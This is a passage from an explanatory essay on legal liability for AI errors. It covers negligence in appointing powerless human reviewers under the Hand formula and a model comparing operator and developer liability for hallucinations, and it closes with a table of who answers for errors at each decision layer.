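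The EU planned a separate directive on AI liability. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) describes it as creating a presumption of fault against AI operators for a broad range of damage. The Commission withdrew the directive, so people with financial losses must rely mainly on national law, discrimination law or the GDPR, which gives a right to compensation for damage caused by unlawful data processing.

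### Is it negligent to appoint a powerless reviewer?

Htin argues that a deployer should be liable for negligence if it puts a person in the loop without designing the work around what people can actually do. On this view, a human reviewer who cannot do the job increases the organisation's liability, although the organisation might expect the reviewer to reduce it.

The argument uses a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which the American judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

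*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a proper review of a flagged claim costs the benefits agency 10 in staff time. About 73 per cent of the flagged claimants are honest, and a wrongful suspension costs each of them 300 even after the agency has paid the arrears. If review would prevent 60 per cent of these suspensions, it would save an average of 0.73 × 0.6 × 300, or about 131, per claim reviewed. An agency that refused to do the review would fail Hand's test, because the review costs less than the loss it would be expected to prevent.

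Having a reviewer can strengthen the case against the organisation. By requiring approval, managers showed that they expected the model to make mistakes. Researchers studying automation bias have warned for years that people under time pressure miss such mistakes, so managers cannot easily claim that the reviewer's failure surprised them.

This matters most when the reviewer has a good excuse. An employer is usually liable for an employee's negligence, but an officer who could not have known about the loan was not negligent. The claimant would then have to show that the organisation itself was careless, for example in setting the quota or designing the screen.

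To succeed with this argument, the claimant must prove that a capable reviewer would have caught the error, and planted-error tests would be useful evidence of that. The argument is also harder to make when a model detects patterns that people cannot see. As Htin concedes, it may be impossible for a doctor to verify such a finding, and the formula cannot require the doctor to do so. The hospital could still be negligent for relying on the tool without testing it.

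Government agencies may owe no duty of care. In *Jones v Department of Employment* (1988), the English Court of Appeal held that an officer who had wrongly refused unemployment benefit owed the claimant no duty of care, partly because Parliament had provided an appeal. A British claimant in the same position would probably have to appeal or seek judicial review. The Hand formula is an American negligence test, and not every American court relies on it.

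After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme, with negligent homicide. The driver pleaded guilty to a lesser offence in 2023. Uber settled with the victim's family. Htin describes the driver as a "liability sponge", a concept similar to Elish's "moral crumple zone", though the driver was at least partly free to act differently.

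### When liability makes people check

De Chiara and colleagues built a mathematical model of how liability affects the behaviour of experts and AI developers. In the model, an expert, such as a doctor, can buy advice from an AI system before choosing between a safe action and a risky one. The expert cannot observe how much the developer chooses to spend on accuracy, but can pay to check the advice after receiving it. Under *operator liability*, the expert pays for any harm to others. Under *developer liability*, the developer pays if the expert followed the system's advice.

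A numerical example shows how the rule changes the expert's behaviour. All but one of the figures come from an illustration by De Chiara and colleagues. The expert gains 4 from the risky action. There is a 30 per cent chance that conditions are bad, in which case the action causes 20 in harm to someone else and 4 in damage to the expert's reputation. Checking costs 0.2 and detects 80 per cent of hallucinations. Suppose also that the AI system is reliable 60 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses at random, so it is right in 80 per cent of cases.

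If the system recommends the risky action, the chance of harm falls from 30 to about 9.7 per cent. Under operator liability, an expert who acts without checking has an expected gain of 4 − 0.097 × 24, or about 1.7. Under developer liability, the expert risks only reputational damage, so the expected gain is 4 − 0.097 × 4, or about 3.6. Checking prevents most of the harm, but the expert also discards some advice that was right by luck.

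| Who pays for harm | Expert's gain without checking | Expert's gain with checking | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert | 1.7 | 2.3 | Checks |
| The developer | 3.6 | 2.7 | Does not check |

Operator liability makes the expert careful. But it gives the developer no reason to improve the system, because the developer does not pay for harm and cannot charge more for improvements customers cannot see. Developer liability gives the developer a reason to improve the system but makes the expert less careful.

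De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability can be the better rule only if it makes the operator check the system's advice. With the figures above, a liable expert checks when the system is reliable between about 14 and 89 per cent of the time. Below that range the expert does not follow the advice, and above it checking is not worthwhile. Once the technology is accurate enough, developer liability is always better in the model, because it still encourages improvement.

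Developer liability has an advantage only when not everyone can observe the system's accuracy. If everyone could, the developer could charge for improvements, and operator liability would produce the best result. Independent tests of error rates might therefore partly substitute for a liability rule.

Another rule would make the developer pay only if the expert had checked the advice. In the model, this leads to too much checking, and experts sometimes check just to shift liability. An organisation that keeps a reviewer mainly to prove that "a human checked" is doing something similar.

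The model is purely theoretical and assumes that the person who checks also chooses the tool and receives the gain, but a benefits officer does neither. If a check caught only 10 per cent of hallucinations at the same cost, checking would no longer be worthwhile for the expert in the example at any level of accuracy. Under the model's assumptions, the main reason for operator liability therefore no longer applies when the reviewer is powerless.

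This seems to contradict Htin, but who should pay depends on why the reviewer is powerless. De Chiara and colleagues treat the cost and quality of checking as fixed. A benefits agency can change both by relaxing a quota or showing the reviewer the claimant's letters, and liability would give it a reason to do so. If nobody could detect the error however well the agency organised the work, making the agency pay would not improve the checking, and the case for making the developer pay would be stronger.

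### Who is likely to answer for each layer

The table applies these rules to the six layers. "Settled" means that legislation or a final ruling establishes the point in the place named.

| Layer | Who is likely to answer for an error | Settled | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded fact | The organisation that keeps the record | EU and UK: it must correct inaccurate personal data | EU: a software manufacturer's liability under the new directive if a false entry leads to injury |
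| Classification | The company that produces the score, and the organisation that relies on it | EU: producing a credit score is itself a decision if lenders draw strongly on it | US: whether Workday's tools unlawfully disadvantaged protected groups |
| Recommendation | The organisation that adopts it, and possibly the vendor | US: an employer can be liable for adopting a biased supervisor's recommendation | US: whether the cat's paw doctrine reaches a model trained on biased ratings |
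| Policy determination | The organisation that applies the rule | England: courts can quash a public body's decision that rests on an unlawful policy | The vendor's share if its code misstates the law, which may depend on the contract |
| Human decision | A professional signer personally; for other employees, usually the employer | US federal courts and England: lawyers must check the authorities they cite | US and England: when a doctor must follow or reject AI advice, and whether appointing a powerless reviewer is negligent |
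| Consequence | The organisation that acted | Michigan: people can seek damages from the state for seizing money in breach of its constitution | EU: how courts will divide the cost of an injury between a manufacturer and a careless user |
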